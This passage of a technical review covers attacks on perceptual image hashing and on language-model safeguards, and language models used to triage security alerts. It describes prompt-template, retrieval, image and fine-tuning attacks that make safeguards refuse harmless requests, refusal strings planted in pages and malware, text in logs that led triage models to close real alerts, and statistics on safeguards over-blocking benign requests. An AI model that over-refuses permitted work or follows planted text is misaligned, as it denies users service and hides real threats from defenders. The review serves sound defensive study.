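Changing one bit of an image's hash defeats a system that requires equal hashes, but many systems also flag an image if its hash differs from a listed one by only a few bits. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that many ordinary edits change less than 10% of the bits, while most pairs of different images differ in more than 30%.

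If a system based on NeuralHash accepted a difference of up to nine bits, it would usually recognise a compressed photo or one rotated by a degree, and an attack that changed a single bit would fail. Mirrored photos would usually still escape detection, as would photos altered with the strongest attack by Struppek and colleagues, who also changed more than half the hash bits of every photo while keeping an average similarity of 0.96.

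Accepting near matches also makes false positives easier to cause. With a tolerance of nine bits, each listed hash would match about 1.4 trillion possible hashes instead of one. That is still a tiny fraction of all 96-bit values, but an attacker trying to make a harmless photo match would only need to get its hash within nine bits of the target.

Researchers disagree about how well near-match systems withstand attack. Madden and colleagues tested NeuralHash and two widely used alternatives, Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ. They assumed that the attacker could see the hash of any image but not the algorithm, could make at most 5,000 queries per image, and could alter the image only slightly. They counted an evasion attack as successful if it changed more than 30% of the hash's bits. On 100 images, their best evasion attacks succeeded 1% of the time against PDQ, 28% against NeuralHash and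 92% against PhotoDNA. None of their attempts brought an image's hash within 10% of a chosen target hash.

Madden and colleagues conclude that all three algorithms are notably robust, and that earlier studies were too pessimistic because they set no realistic limits on queries or visible damage. The results for forced matches and for PDQ support this, but a 92% success rate against PhotoDNA does not. One earlier attack on PDQ succeeded 73% of the time with up to eight million queries. A limit of 5,000 queries is reasonable for a system on a company's server, but not for software on the attacker's own computer. Madden and colleagues worked with local copies themselves, and said slow software restricted how many queries they could make.

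Their results are consistent with the 90.81% that Struppek and colleagues achieved, because those attacks used the network's internals. The two studies apply to different systems. An Educated Guesswork post about Apple's plan explains that perceptual hashes are harder to evade than cryptographic hashes, but make it easier for anyone who knows the algorithm to forge a match. Companies that scan images on their own servers can try to keep the algorithm secret. Apple's design put NeuralHash on every phone, so a realistic test had to assume that the attacker had it.

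Madden and colleagues also tested a defence that randomly flips 10% of the bits in each hash, which makes it harder for an attacker to learn from repeated queries. It cut the success rate of their best attack on PhotoDNA from 92% to 27%. The defence would not work with exact matching, and a near-match system would have to accept larger differences to recognise genuine copies. For example, if an ordinary edit had already changed 10% of the bits, the defence would raise the total to about 18%.

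A more recent proposal, *Double Down on Defense* (2026), aims to strengthen existing neural-network hashes against evasion without retraining them. With the defence on, NeuralHash still produced no accidental collisions between unrelated images, but the rate for another algorithm, HybridHash, rose from 0.05% to 0.30%, or from 50 to 300 false matches per 100,000 comparisons.

### What a hash reveals about a photo

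NeuralHash computes its 96-bit hash from features that describe what an image looks like, so the hash may retain some of that information. To test this, Struppek and colleagues trained a classifier on the hashes of photos from 1,000 classes, such as pandas and particular breeds of dog. Given only the hash of a new photo, the classifier named the right class 4.34% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. The right class was among its ten best guesses 17.75% of the time.

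With a 4.34% success rate, an attacker learns little about any one photo, but the leak could matter for a person with thousands of them. The classifier did much better on some classes, correctly identifying 52% of website screenshots and 36% of pandas. Someone with all of a user's hashes might therefore learn that the user kept many screenshots, without learning what was on them.

Other researchers have tried to reconstruct the image itself from its hash, which is called hash inversion. Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (*Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, 2024) trained a network on 1,000 celebrity photos paired with their hashes. After about 86 hours of training on a graphics processor from 2015, the network could turn the hash of a new celebrity photo into an approximate face. Hair colour, hair length and face shape often resembled the original. Results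 were best for PhotoDNA, which has the longest hashes.

Madden and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion. They could partly reconstruct celebrity faces and handwritten digits from PhotoDNA hashes, but not from PDQ or NeuralHash, and the reconstructed faces were not recognisable as particular people. With more varied photos, the method failed for all three algorithms. They argue that their network succeeds mainly when the images have a similar layout, because it can then fill in details missing from the hash.

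The figures from Hawkes and colleagues don't rule out this explanation. They measured success by hashing the reconstructed image and counting how many bits agreed with the original's hash. Faces reconstructed from NeuralHash values scored 73% using NeuralHash, but only 53% using PDQ. Two random hashes would agree on about half their bits, although Hawkes and colleagues interpret a score of 50% as half of the image's features being correct. Any two centred portraits would probably score higher than 50%, so a fair test would also compare each reconstruction with photos of other celebrities. The examples show that hashes can reveal something about a face, but they don't establish that a stranger could identify the person, or how well the method would work on intimate photos.

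The risk also depends on who can see the hashes. Apple's plan kept them encrypted unless an account passed the threshold. Take It Down is an NCMEC service for people worried about sexual images of themselves taken before they were 18. It calculates a PDQ hash on the user's device and sends it to NCMEC, which makes it available to social media companies. The service told users that nobody could recreate an image from its hash. Hawkes and colleagues wrote to NCMEC twice in 2023 to dispute this, but had received no reply when they published.

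They recommend private set intersection, the cryptographic method that Apple had planned to use for matching. With it, a company would learn only the hashes that matched images already on its servers. No existing version fitted Take It Down's three-way arrangement and billions of images, so they left the design to future work. Meanwhile, they suggest that people think carefully before reporting an image that may never appear online. However, a hash reported in advance can stop the first upload, and people who decide not to report give up that protection.

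An attacker could also use forced matches to breach confidentiality. Struppek and colleagues describe a government that alters pictures popular with its critics so that they match listed hashes, then spreads them on social media. The system would flag accounts that saved enough of the pictures, revealing who the critics were. Apple said its reviewers would see that the pictures were not CSAM and report no one, and that it would refuse any request to report other material. The second hash should also reject such pictures. These protections would work only if Apple could resist pressure from that government, and a system without human review would lack the most important one.

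### Apple's withdrawal and the position in 2026

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021, about a month after announcing it. In December 2022, Apple said it would not go ahead. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, it said companies could protect children without "combing through personal data". It chose instead to develop Communication Safety, a feature that warns children about nude images on their own devices.

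TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023) reports that Apple gave its reasons only later, in a reply to the Heat Initiative, a child safety group. In that letter of 31 August 2023, Apple (2023) said it could not build the system "without ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users" (quoted by Hawkes and colleagues). This objection is broader than the problem of collisions, which Apple had said its second hash and reviewers could handle.

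Nicolas's *CSAM-Streit* (2026) reports that Apple still did not scan iCloud for such images in July 2026. On 14 July, a US federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by two people who accused the company of failing to limit the spread of abuse images on iCloud. BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that Apple relied on Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from liability for what users post. The judge found that no existing law requires companies to search for such material, and left any change to lawmakers. 凤凰网's *美国法院裁定苹果无需为iCloud用户上传内容担责，328亿美元CSAM集体诉讼被驳回* (2026) adds that a similar lawsuit by West Virginia, filed in February, was still pending.

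Perceptual hashing is still used elsewhere, but its developers are cautious about relying on it alone. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of ways to establish where images, audio and video come from, concluded that perceptual hashing cannot confirm a file's origin with high confidence. The study still recommends it for manual investigations, where an expert can examine the match before anyone acts on it.

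## Triggering false positives in the safeguards of language models

A safeguard model is a classifier that reads a user's request or a language model's answer and blocks it if it seems unsafe. Safeguard models usually act immediately, without human review, whereas Apple planned to have people check NeuralHash's matches before it reported anyone. A false positive therefore denies service to a user even if no analyst ever sees it. An attacker who can reliably cause false positives can stop chosen people from using a chatbot, or stop a malware scanner that uses a language model from reading a file, without overloading any reviewers.

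### Why safeguards block harmless requests

Meta's Llama Guard is a family of language models that anyone can download, trained only to act as safeguards. Llama Guard takes a conversation and a list of forbidden categories, labels the conversation "safe" or "unsafe", and names the violated category if unsafe. Developers also train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and many services combine this training with a separate safeguard model.

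SpamBayes and safety-trained language models both learn from examples and can pick up misleading cues. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) explains that harmful requests in the training data also contain harmless wording, which the model learns to associate with refusal. SpamBayes similarly learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests from an authorised cyber defence competition. The models refused 12.2% overall. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained security terms such as "exploit", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them.

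### Text hidden in a prompt template

Most research on attacks against safeguards concerns harmful requests that get past them. In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) instead studied attacks that make a safeguard block safe requests. The first version, from October 2024, appears to be the earliest full description of denial of service through false positives.

Their main attack uses the prompt template, the fixed text that a program adds to whatever the user types. Let *u* be the user's text, *t* the template and *t*′ the attacker's altered template. If *f* is 1 when the safeguard blocks a request and 0 otherwise, the attacker wants

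*f*(*u* + *t*) = 0 and *f*(*u* + *t*′) = 1

for every harmless *u*. The attacker does not know what the user will type, so the same added text has to work with many different requests.

The search for this text starts with an openly harmful request, which a user would easily notice in the template. Software repeatedly replaces or deletes parts of the request, favouring versions that still cause blocks but are shorter and less like the original. An attacker who has the safeguard's parameters can use gradients to choose the replacements. An attacker without the parameters makes random changes and observes the responses.

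Zhang and colleagues tested three generations of Llama Guard and three chatbots on general questions, programming, mathematics and reasoning tasks. The table gives some of the results with the added text at the end of the request:

| Safeguard | Attacker's access | Harmless requests blocked | Average length of added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Parameters | 98.8% | 40 characters |
| Llama Guard 3 | Queries only | 85.1% | 12 characters |
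| GPT-3.5's own refusals | Queries only | 52.7% | 14 characters |
| GPT-4o's own refusals | Queries only | 15.5% | 16 characters |

Banning special characters and a list of toxic words from the attacker's added text hardly protected Llama Guard 3. It still wrongly blocked 97.6% of requests, although the added text grew to 49 characters. The attack worked less well on long requests and when the text appeared at a random position.

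These figures are for models from 2024 and earlier, and even among those, the attack's success depended heavily on the target model. Text designed for Llama Guard 3 made GPT-4o refuse only 0.7% of requests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning protected GPT-4o, but they did not test this, and GPT-4o normally answers without a separate reasoning stage.

Two existing defences reduced the attack's success rate on the safeguards whose parameters the attacker knew, but it remained at 40% or more. One defence randomly alters the request, and the other adds protective text designed to counteract the attacker's. The defences also reduced detection of harmful requests to below 30% and raised the false-positive rate on ordinary requests to above 10%.

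### How realistic the access is

To change a template, the attacker has to break into the user's software or persuade the user to install a bad template. Zhang and colleagues point out that AnythingLLM, a program for building language-model applications, had 46 recorded vulnerabilities, most involving improper access to files. But someone who can rewrite a program's files can usually do worse than block requests, such as stealing data. Hidden text helps the attacker by making the failure look like an overcautious safeguard, but once the user suspects the template, restoring the original solves the problem.

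The attack is more realistic when a model reads material from strangers. Many assistants search a collection of documents and add the results to the user's question. In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) planted documents that contained a forbidden request, along with text resembling an expected question so that the search would find them. The attacker needed no access to the user's computer or the language model.

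With one planted document per target question, GPT-4 failed to answer 79% of the questions in one dataset and about 25% in each of two others, even though the collections contained between 2.7 million and 8.8 million ordinary texts. However, the attacker had to guess the questions in advance, and the models are now old.

Newer safeguards that examine images have a similar weakness. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who posts slightly altered photos online and waits for people to use them in requests. The attack adjusts a harmless photo until its features, which the safeguard computes much as NeuralHash does, resemble those of many unsafe images. The photo then looks unsafe to the model whatever the user asks about it. The attack succeeded about 85% of the time when guided by 100 unsafe images and about 38% of the time when guided by one.

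Four safeguards blocked 76–86% of realistic requests in the main dataset when the photos were altered. With the unaltered photos, they blocked at most 0.4%, partly because the researchers had excluded photos and prompts that already caused blocks. When the alterations were limited more tightly, compressing the photos lowered the attack's success rate against one safeguard only from 78% to 71%, and smoothing them lowered it to 61%.

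The attacker needed the safeguard's parameters, and photos made for one safeguard worked on another less than 4% of the time. A service that keeps its safeguard secret is therefore much harder to attack this way than one that uses a public model. The strongest attack could alter each pixel by up to 6% of its full range, which might be visible in plain areas such as sky, although Shi and colleagues call the changes imperceptible.

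### Poisoned fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues also describe poisoning the data used for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a task. Ten examples pairing harmless requests with refusals made GPT-3.5 refuse 57.4% of harmless requests, but GPT-4o refused only 2.3%. They also used 20 examples to teach each model to refuse requests containing an innocent-looking phrase. GPT-3.5 then refused 77.8% of requests with the phrase, and GPT-4o refused 12.5%. The paper's introduction describes the 78% as universal denial, although the attacker also has to get the phrase into every request.

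A model that refuses most requests will not stay in service for long. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) instead targeted refusals at chosen topics. The training data paired questions about one group with refusals, and the same questions about other groups with normal answers, so the model learned to refuse because of the group and not the type of question. With 2% of its training data poisoned, Llama 3.1 8B refused about 72% of requests on the chosen topics. In tests on older models with more poisoned data, the refusal rate on unrelated topics stayed at around 2%.

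In one application, a model that screened job applicants refused to summarise the CVs of graduates from a chosen university. This opened a gap of 27 percentage points between their selection rate and that of other applicants. The operator might not notice this from the overall refusal rate, because most applicants would be unaffected.

Few outsiders can alter a large company's training data directly, but Al Mamun and colleagues describe an easier method. The attacker publishes an adapter, a small file that customises an existing model, on a site where developers share models. When someone installs the adapter, it makes their model refuse some harmless requests.

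### Web pages and files that made models refuse

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a test string that always made Claude refuse, so developers could check how their software handled refusals. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that anyone could put the string in a document, web page or program output that Claude would later read. If an application stored the conversation and sent it back with each new request, Claude kept refusing until someone removed the string. Anthropic had disabled this behaviour by May 2026.

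*The Refusal String Attack* (2026) gives a first-hand account of an attack on a Claude-based agent. Someone put a string that triggers refusals on the agent's Wikipedia talk page, which the agent read during its scheduled runs. Each run stopped without an error message, and finding the cause took twelve hours. The case shows how much trouble a refusal can cause when software is not built to handle one, but it is not evidence of a classifier error, because the string worked as designed.

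*The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes an attempt in June 2026 to trigger real safeguards with a sample of the Shai-Hulud worm, which spreads through packages of program code. The attackers had put text about a commonly blocked subject above the malicious code so that an AI scanner would refuse to analyse the file. The malware would then pass if the scanning system treated a refusal as "nothing found".

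Cohen gave the file to several models. Claude's safeguard blocked the analysis in every setting, and Gemini's blocked it through the API but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and identified the malware. Sometimes a model had started to describe the malicious code before the safeguard removed its answer. By blocking a legitimate request for analysis, a false positive in the safeguard could cause a false negative in the malware scanner.

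Another security company, Socket, found a similar header in a related program called Hades. In an analysis quoted in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), Socket stresses that conventional detection rules and checks of a program's behaviour still work.

Other tests had mixed results. *Acoda* (2026) added a dangerous-looking code example that would never run, and models refused to analyse the altered code less than half the time. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 ignored irrelevant text about weapons in all seven tests and recognised it as dead code or an attempt at manipulation. But it refused to help with readable functions that worked like real malware. It also refused harmless code in all five runs when the request described the task as security work, and in none of the five runs when it didn't.

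The difference between this result and Cohen's may come from where the refusal happens. A model can identify a passage as irrelevant, but a separate safeguard may block the whole input because of that passage. The two tests also used different text and may have used different versions of Claude.

Cohen recommends treating a refusal as a missing result and sending the file to other software or a person. This prevents malware from passing unexamined, but it gives attackers another way to create work for defenders. If someone added text that triggers a refusal to thousands of harmless packages, each could require a separate check.

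### Blocking requests and exhausting computing power

An energy-latency attack also denies service, but by making the system do too much computation. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, attacked safeguards that write out an analysis before approving each action of an AI agent. They planted text resembling the safeguard's analysis form, which led it to continue the analysis at great length. The text worked on eight models it was not designed for, making them produce 13 to 63 times their usual output.

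An attack that consumes computing power raises costs and response times, so an operator monitoring the servers can notice it. It can also delay requests that don't contain the planted text, because they wait in the same queue. A false positive uses little computing power and affects only requests that contain the attacker's text or image. The servers appear to run normally, and each blocked request looks like one the safeguard was right to block. Frichette therefore recommends an alert for sudden increases in refusals.

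An operator who limits the time or length of the analysis must choose whether to allow or block unchecked actions, as with a slow file scanner. Blocking them denies service, just as a false positive does.

### Wrongful blocks without an attacker

Safeguards also block many harmless requests when nobody is attacking them, sometimes by design. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block to reduce the chance of missing a harmful one. The company made this margin much larger for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. When a classifier blocks a request, a less capable model answers instead, so the user usually gets worse service rather than none.

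Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. The 85% covers all such blocks, including correct ones, and does not show what share of harmless questions the classifier still blocks.

Anthropic had earlier said, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes correct interventions, and an average can hide large differences between users. In a small test published under a pseudonym on seconds0.pages.dev, Fable 5 blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions. It blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology but none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. The test probably predates the August update, so it is weak evidence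 of the current rate.

For comparison, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 4% for a new research safeguard. The test used harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as one in which "bomb" means failing an exam, so the rate on everyday questions should be lower.

Comparisons also depend on what a company counts as a false positive. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 says that the model's safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, and defines these as uses "the classifier is not intended to block". In its explanation of the safety margin, however, Anthropic defines them as "genuinely benign prompts being blocked". A harmless request that falls within the margin is a false positive only under the second definition, so a company that used the first could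 widen the margin and block more harmless requests without reporting more false positives.

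## Security analysts and language models as reviewers of alerts

Unlike safeguard models, most intrusion detectors only raise alerts and leave the decision to people, so an attacker who floods a detector is attacking its reviewers. Analysts often silence rules that constantly cause false alarms, which can hide real intrusions for years. Language models can review far more alerts than people can, but in tests from late 2026 they closed many alerts about real intrusions.

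### The queue and what is in it

An analyst who triages alerts in a security operations centre can make two kinds of mistake. Escalating a harmless alert wastes the time of more experienced colleagues. Closing a real one is worse because nobody may look at it again, as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*.

Escalating an alert does not guarantee a response. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes the theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target in 2013. Target's new $1.6 million detection system recognised the malware, and analysts in Bangalore escalated the alert to a second team in Minneapolis, which took no action. Target's staff had also switched off a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically. According to the paper, switching off such features is common, because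 staff who see many false positives do not trust a detector with actions that could interrupt the business.

Researchers surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21 at seven centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives and two disagreed. Eighteen thought a person had to take part in the first analysis of an event. The samples were small, and the researchers recruited through senior managers, so the answers may not represent the profession.

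In the interviews, analysts used "false positive" to mean two things. A false alarm has no real security event behind it. A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matches its rule, but that the organisation chooses to ignore because the activity has a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule may correctly report an outdated version of Java that a company needs for an old program. The analysts attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers. More accurate rules would not remove these alerts, because the rules already match correctly. A reviewer needs to know about the company to recognise them, and an attacker who exploits the old version of Java may benefit from the analysts' habit of ignoring the alert.

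The number of alerts varies widely between organisations. The centre that Yang, Chen and colleagues studied received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which about one in 10,000 was linked to a true attack. At 20 seconds each, reading them all would take between 17 and 93 eight-hour shifts a day. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) reports from the same study that 49% of the alerts were benign triggers and 27% were failed attack attempts. *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, 2019) reports that a university's monitoring system raised only about 100 alarms a day. At one software company, Uetz and colleagues recorded more than 13,000 false alerts in under six days from a single detector on 44 servers.

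### An experiment with 50 alerts

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) tested whether people judge alerts less well when more of them are false. Its "false alarm rate" is the share of alerts that are false (one minus precision), not the detector's false-positive rate.

Each participant played a junior analyst and reviewed 50 alerts about "impossible travel", in which the same user logs in from two distant cities within a short time. A guide listed typical travel times and innocent explanations, such as software that hides a user's location. One group saw 25 true and 25 false alarms, and the other saw seven true and 43 false ones. The median results were as follows:

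| Measure | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms that the participant escalated (sensitivity) | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alarms that were true (precision) | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The difference in sensitivity was not statistically significant. Layman and Roden describe precision as 47% lower in the second group, but the drop from 80% to 33% is 47 percentage points, or about 59% in relative terms.

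Much of this drop follows from the larger share of false alarms in the second group. Suppose that everyone escalates 80% of true alarms and 20% of false ones. The first group would escalate 20 true and five false alarms, a precision of 80%. The second would escalate an average of 5.6 true and 8.6 false alarms, a precision of 39%, despite judging each alert just as well. In the experiment, the average share of correct decisions was almost the same in both groups, at 75% and 76%. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that false alarms made people worse at judging alerts, but it does show that a larger share of the alerts they escalated were false.

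The second group worked 40% more slowly, perhaps because people who rarely saw a true alarm had to think harder about what one looked like. But the groups also differed in other ways. Layman and Roden say they assigned participants at random, but Roden reports in a master's thesis, which appears to describe the same sessions, that a mistake put all 20 students from one class in the first group. People who volunteered individually took longer on average, and most of them were in the second group.

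The thesis also gives the second group's false alarm rate as 96%, with two true alarms and 48 false ones. The group sizes and average times match those in the later paper, so Layman and Roden seem to have rescored five alerts as true, though the paper does not explain the change. Under the original scoring, the second group caught 98% of true alarms on average and the first group 84%, which led Roden to suggest that frequent false alarms might improve sensitivity. The evidence is weak because each person in the second group saw only two true alarms, and Roden had designed one of them to be obvious.

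Of the 52 participants, 41 came from two university courses, and Roden classified only two as experienced in cybersecurity. Real analysts know more, but they also encounter attacks much less often. Layman and Roden cite a 2018 experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails when 99% of the emails were harmless, but not when malicious emails were more common. Sensitivity might also have fallen in the alert experiment if true alarms had been that rare.

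### Ordinary noise and deliberate floods

Layman and Roden changed the proportion of false alarms but kept the number of alerts at 50, and everyone finished the task. In a flood of alerts, most of the true alerts that are missed are ones nobody reads. In the earlier Snort example, analysts could review 1,200 of 11,090 alerts, including about 10 of the 90 true ones. If they recognised 86% of the true alerts they read, they would escalate about eight. If each review also took 21.4 seconds instead of 15.6 (both averages from the experiment), they would have time for only about 875 reviews and would escalate about six.

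*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) provides some evidence about volume from a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. The analysts could tolerate ten false positives a day. When the number of people and the amount of traffic grew tenfold, one detection system found 32% of attacks within this limit, down from 62%.

Analysts can get used to ordinary noise, such as a backup program that causes the same alert every night, and they can adjust the rule. But an attacker can choose when false alarms arrive, which machines they concern and how closely they resemble a planned intrusion. None of the studies in this section tested a deliberate flood of false alarms, so applying their results to one requires some guesswork.

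### How silencing a rule turns false alarms into misses

When a rule causes too many false alarms, its maintainer can add an exclusion, a condition under which the rule raises no alert. For example, one rule detected the deletion of important scheduled tasks on Windows computers. Upgrades of Microsoft's antivirus program also deleted such tasks, so the maintainer excluded accounts that belong to machines rather than people.

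Dhananjeyan and U examined what happens to exclusions over time in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations use. They compared successive versions of each rule over nine years. Let *E* be the number of exclusion conditions in a rule, *V* the number of values listed in those conditions, and *S* the number of conditions that define what the rule looks for. A revision counts as suppression when

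(Δ*E* > 0, or Δ*E* = 0 and Δ*V* > 0) and Δ*S* ≤ 0,

where Δ is the change from one version to the next. The last part leaves out revisions that add an exclusion only because the rule now looks for something new.

Among 8,234 revisions, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of the exclusions were still in force after three years. When Dhananjeyan checked a sample by hand, about 83% of the revisions that the test had classified as suppression were classified correctly. That was one person's judgement, and 22.5% of the sample was too unclear to classify.

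An exclusion may last because it stops the alerts that would make someone reconsider it. Maintainers did not seem to prioritise the riskiest cases, since exclusions lasted about as long in rules that were the collection's only defence against a technique as in rules with alternatives.

Some exclusions are also easy to exploit. Among those that named a file or folder, an attacker could match 64.1% of the values without special privileges. For instance, if a rule ignores any program called chrome.exe, an attacker can give malware that name.

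A short flood could therefore have a lasting effect. Suppose a team responds by excluding activity that would have caused one true alert a month. The exclusions in SigmaHQ stayed in force for an average of 978 of their first 1,095 days, so the team would miss about 32 true alerts in three years. This is a larger version of the target conditioning that Patton and colleagues described in 2001. Automatic expiry after 30 days would reduce the loss to about one alert, but the false alarms would return if their cause remained.

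The study supports only part of this scenario. SigmaHQ's maintainers mentioned false positives or similar problems in their notes on 31% of suppressions and 3% of unrelated revisions, which supports the link between noise and exclusions. However, the study examined the text of public rules and observed no attacks, and the maintainers respond to reports from many organisations instead of defending one network. A team that recognises a flood might also wait for it to end instead of changing its rules.

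Software can also silence a rule without anyone deciding to do so. Some of Canale's detection systems gave less weight to signals from rules that fired often:

weight = *s* ÷ (1 + *f* ÷ 10),

where *s* is the signal's original score and *f* is the number of times its rule fires in a day. A signal with a score of 0.9 has a weight of 0.45 if its rule fires ten times a day, and about 0.03 if it fires 300 times. Rarity weighting greatly reduced false positives overall. But when staff installed 300 new harmless programs a day, the share of attacks involving new malicious programs that the system caught fell from 70% to 5%. An attacker who could make the same rule fire as often might get the same result, and no analyst would have to lose patience first.

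### Ranking alerts by risk

Ranking alerts is less drastic than excluding them because low-ranked alerts stay in the queue. Uetz and colleagues, whose ranking method the Snort section describes, calculated how many true alerts analysts would find if they could read only the top tenth of the queue. In a dataset of 9,186 alerts, their method put 43 of the 44 true alerts in the top tenth, while ranking by severity alone put about 29 there. In another dataset, of 1,819 alerts, their method put 50 of the 51 true alerts in the top tenth, and ranking by severity put about eight there. They chose the ranking weights for each dataset using only the other seven, so they did not test the weights on the data used to choose them.

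The method judges an alert using both earlier alerts and those that arrive up to 30 minutes later. When Uetz and colleagues used only earlier alerts, the average area under the ROC curve fell from 0.92 to 0.75. A centre that needs to react immediately would therefore lose much of the benefit.

Uetz and colleagues did not test a flood meant to distract analysts from an intrusion elsewhere, but argue that it would work equally well without ranking. That is not always true. Suppose the analysts can read 919 alerts, a tenth of the first dataset, and the attacker adds 1,000:

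- If all the added alerts rank above the real ones, the analysts find none of the 44.
- If the analysts pick alerts at random, they find about four.
- If the added alerts rank below the real ones, the analysts still find 43.

Ranking can therefore make a flood of alerts either harmless or completely effective. The number and variety of alerts on one machine, both of which a tool like Stick can increase, made up about two-thirds of the ranking weight on average.

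### What language models close

A language model can read every alert in the queue and pass on only those that seem to need a person. In Canale's simulation, software first combined related signals into alerts. A model then received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it. If the model answered "benign" with at least 70% confidence, the system closed the alert. The table compares the results without a model and with two of Google's:

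| Measure | No model | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives left per day | 32.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Alerts closed that showed an attack | – | 31 of 59 | 21 of 59 |
| Detected attacks left with no alert | – | 17 of 39 | 12 of 39 |
| Recall (share of all 73 attacks) | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

The models closed about 90% of the false positives, but also between a third and a half of the alerts that showed an attack. Some attacks remained in the queue because they had caused several alerts. With either model, about 88% of the remaining alerts were true, so an operator who looked only at the queue would probably think the system was working very well. Canale ran Gemini 4 at a low reasoning setting, and the model might have missed fewer attacks at a higher one.

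Tsegai and colleagues studied why models dismiss real alerts. They replayed logs from a test network and gave the model 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to attacks. Unlike Canale's models, theirs had to search the logs for evidence. They tried five common ways of organising the work, including a single quick investigation, a vote among three investigations and an investigation in which the model reviewed its own conclusion. The quick investigation missed the fewest attack alerts, at 40.4%, and the worst approach missed 70.2%.

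A common mistake was to treat an empty search result as evidence that nothing had happened. A search can also come back empty because the model looked in the wrong place or at the wrong time. In one approach, the model dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. Asking the model to review its own work made its decisions worse. In one version, it corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong.

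Tsegai and colleagues then split the work between several agents. One investigates and commits to a conclusion, another challenges that conclusion without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third decides. Closing an alert requires either evidence of a harmless explanation or a sufficiently complete search. This design missed only 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people, close to the 18.0% that were attacks.

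The test was easier than it appears from these figures, because two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have beaten the new design, which caught 218 attack alerts and escalated 12 harmless ones. On 337 alerts from a different recording, the design missed one of 20 attack alerts and escalated two harmless ones. This result is more encouraging, but the sample is small.

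Real queues also contain far fewer attacks. If the design escalated about 1.2% of harmless alerts, as in the main test, a centre with 100,000 alerts a day would get about 1,200 false escalations daily. If ten of those 100,000 alerts were attacks, fewer than 1% of the escalated alerts would be attacks.

The main experiments used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, so its search mistakes may be less common in current models. But Canale's results with Gemini 4 show that a much newer model can still close many real alerts.

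### Limiting what a model may close

Canale had better results when a fixed policy limited what the model could decide. Alerts with a risk score of at least 0.9 went straight to analysts, as did certain rare and severe signals. The model could close other alerts only if its confidence that they were harmless was at least 90%. Canale also improved the detection stage, so an attack was more likely to cause several alerts.

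In three simulated two-day periods, the detectors found 127 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts whatever Gemini 4 decided, and the model lost none of the other 25. It also cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new periods, it lost four of the 23 attacks that depended on its decision, which was still far fewer than without the policy.

An attacker could still flood the analysts under this policy, because chaff with a risk score above 0.9 would skip the model and go straight to them. Raising the limit would let the model filter this chaff, but would also give it more chances to close real alerts. The attacker can also try to influence the model's decisions. Canale found that plausible explanations written into log fields sometimes caused a model to close a real alert.

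### When a triage model learns from the flood

A company could also train its own triage model on past alerts, which would give attackers an opportunity for poisoning. Canale's training experiments involved no poisoning, but they show how such a model might learn to close too much. During reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for good answers, the main rewards were:

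| Decision | False positive | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Close the alert | 1 | −1 |
| Send it for review | 0 | 0.5 |

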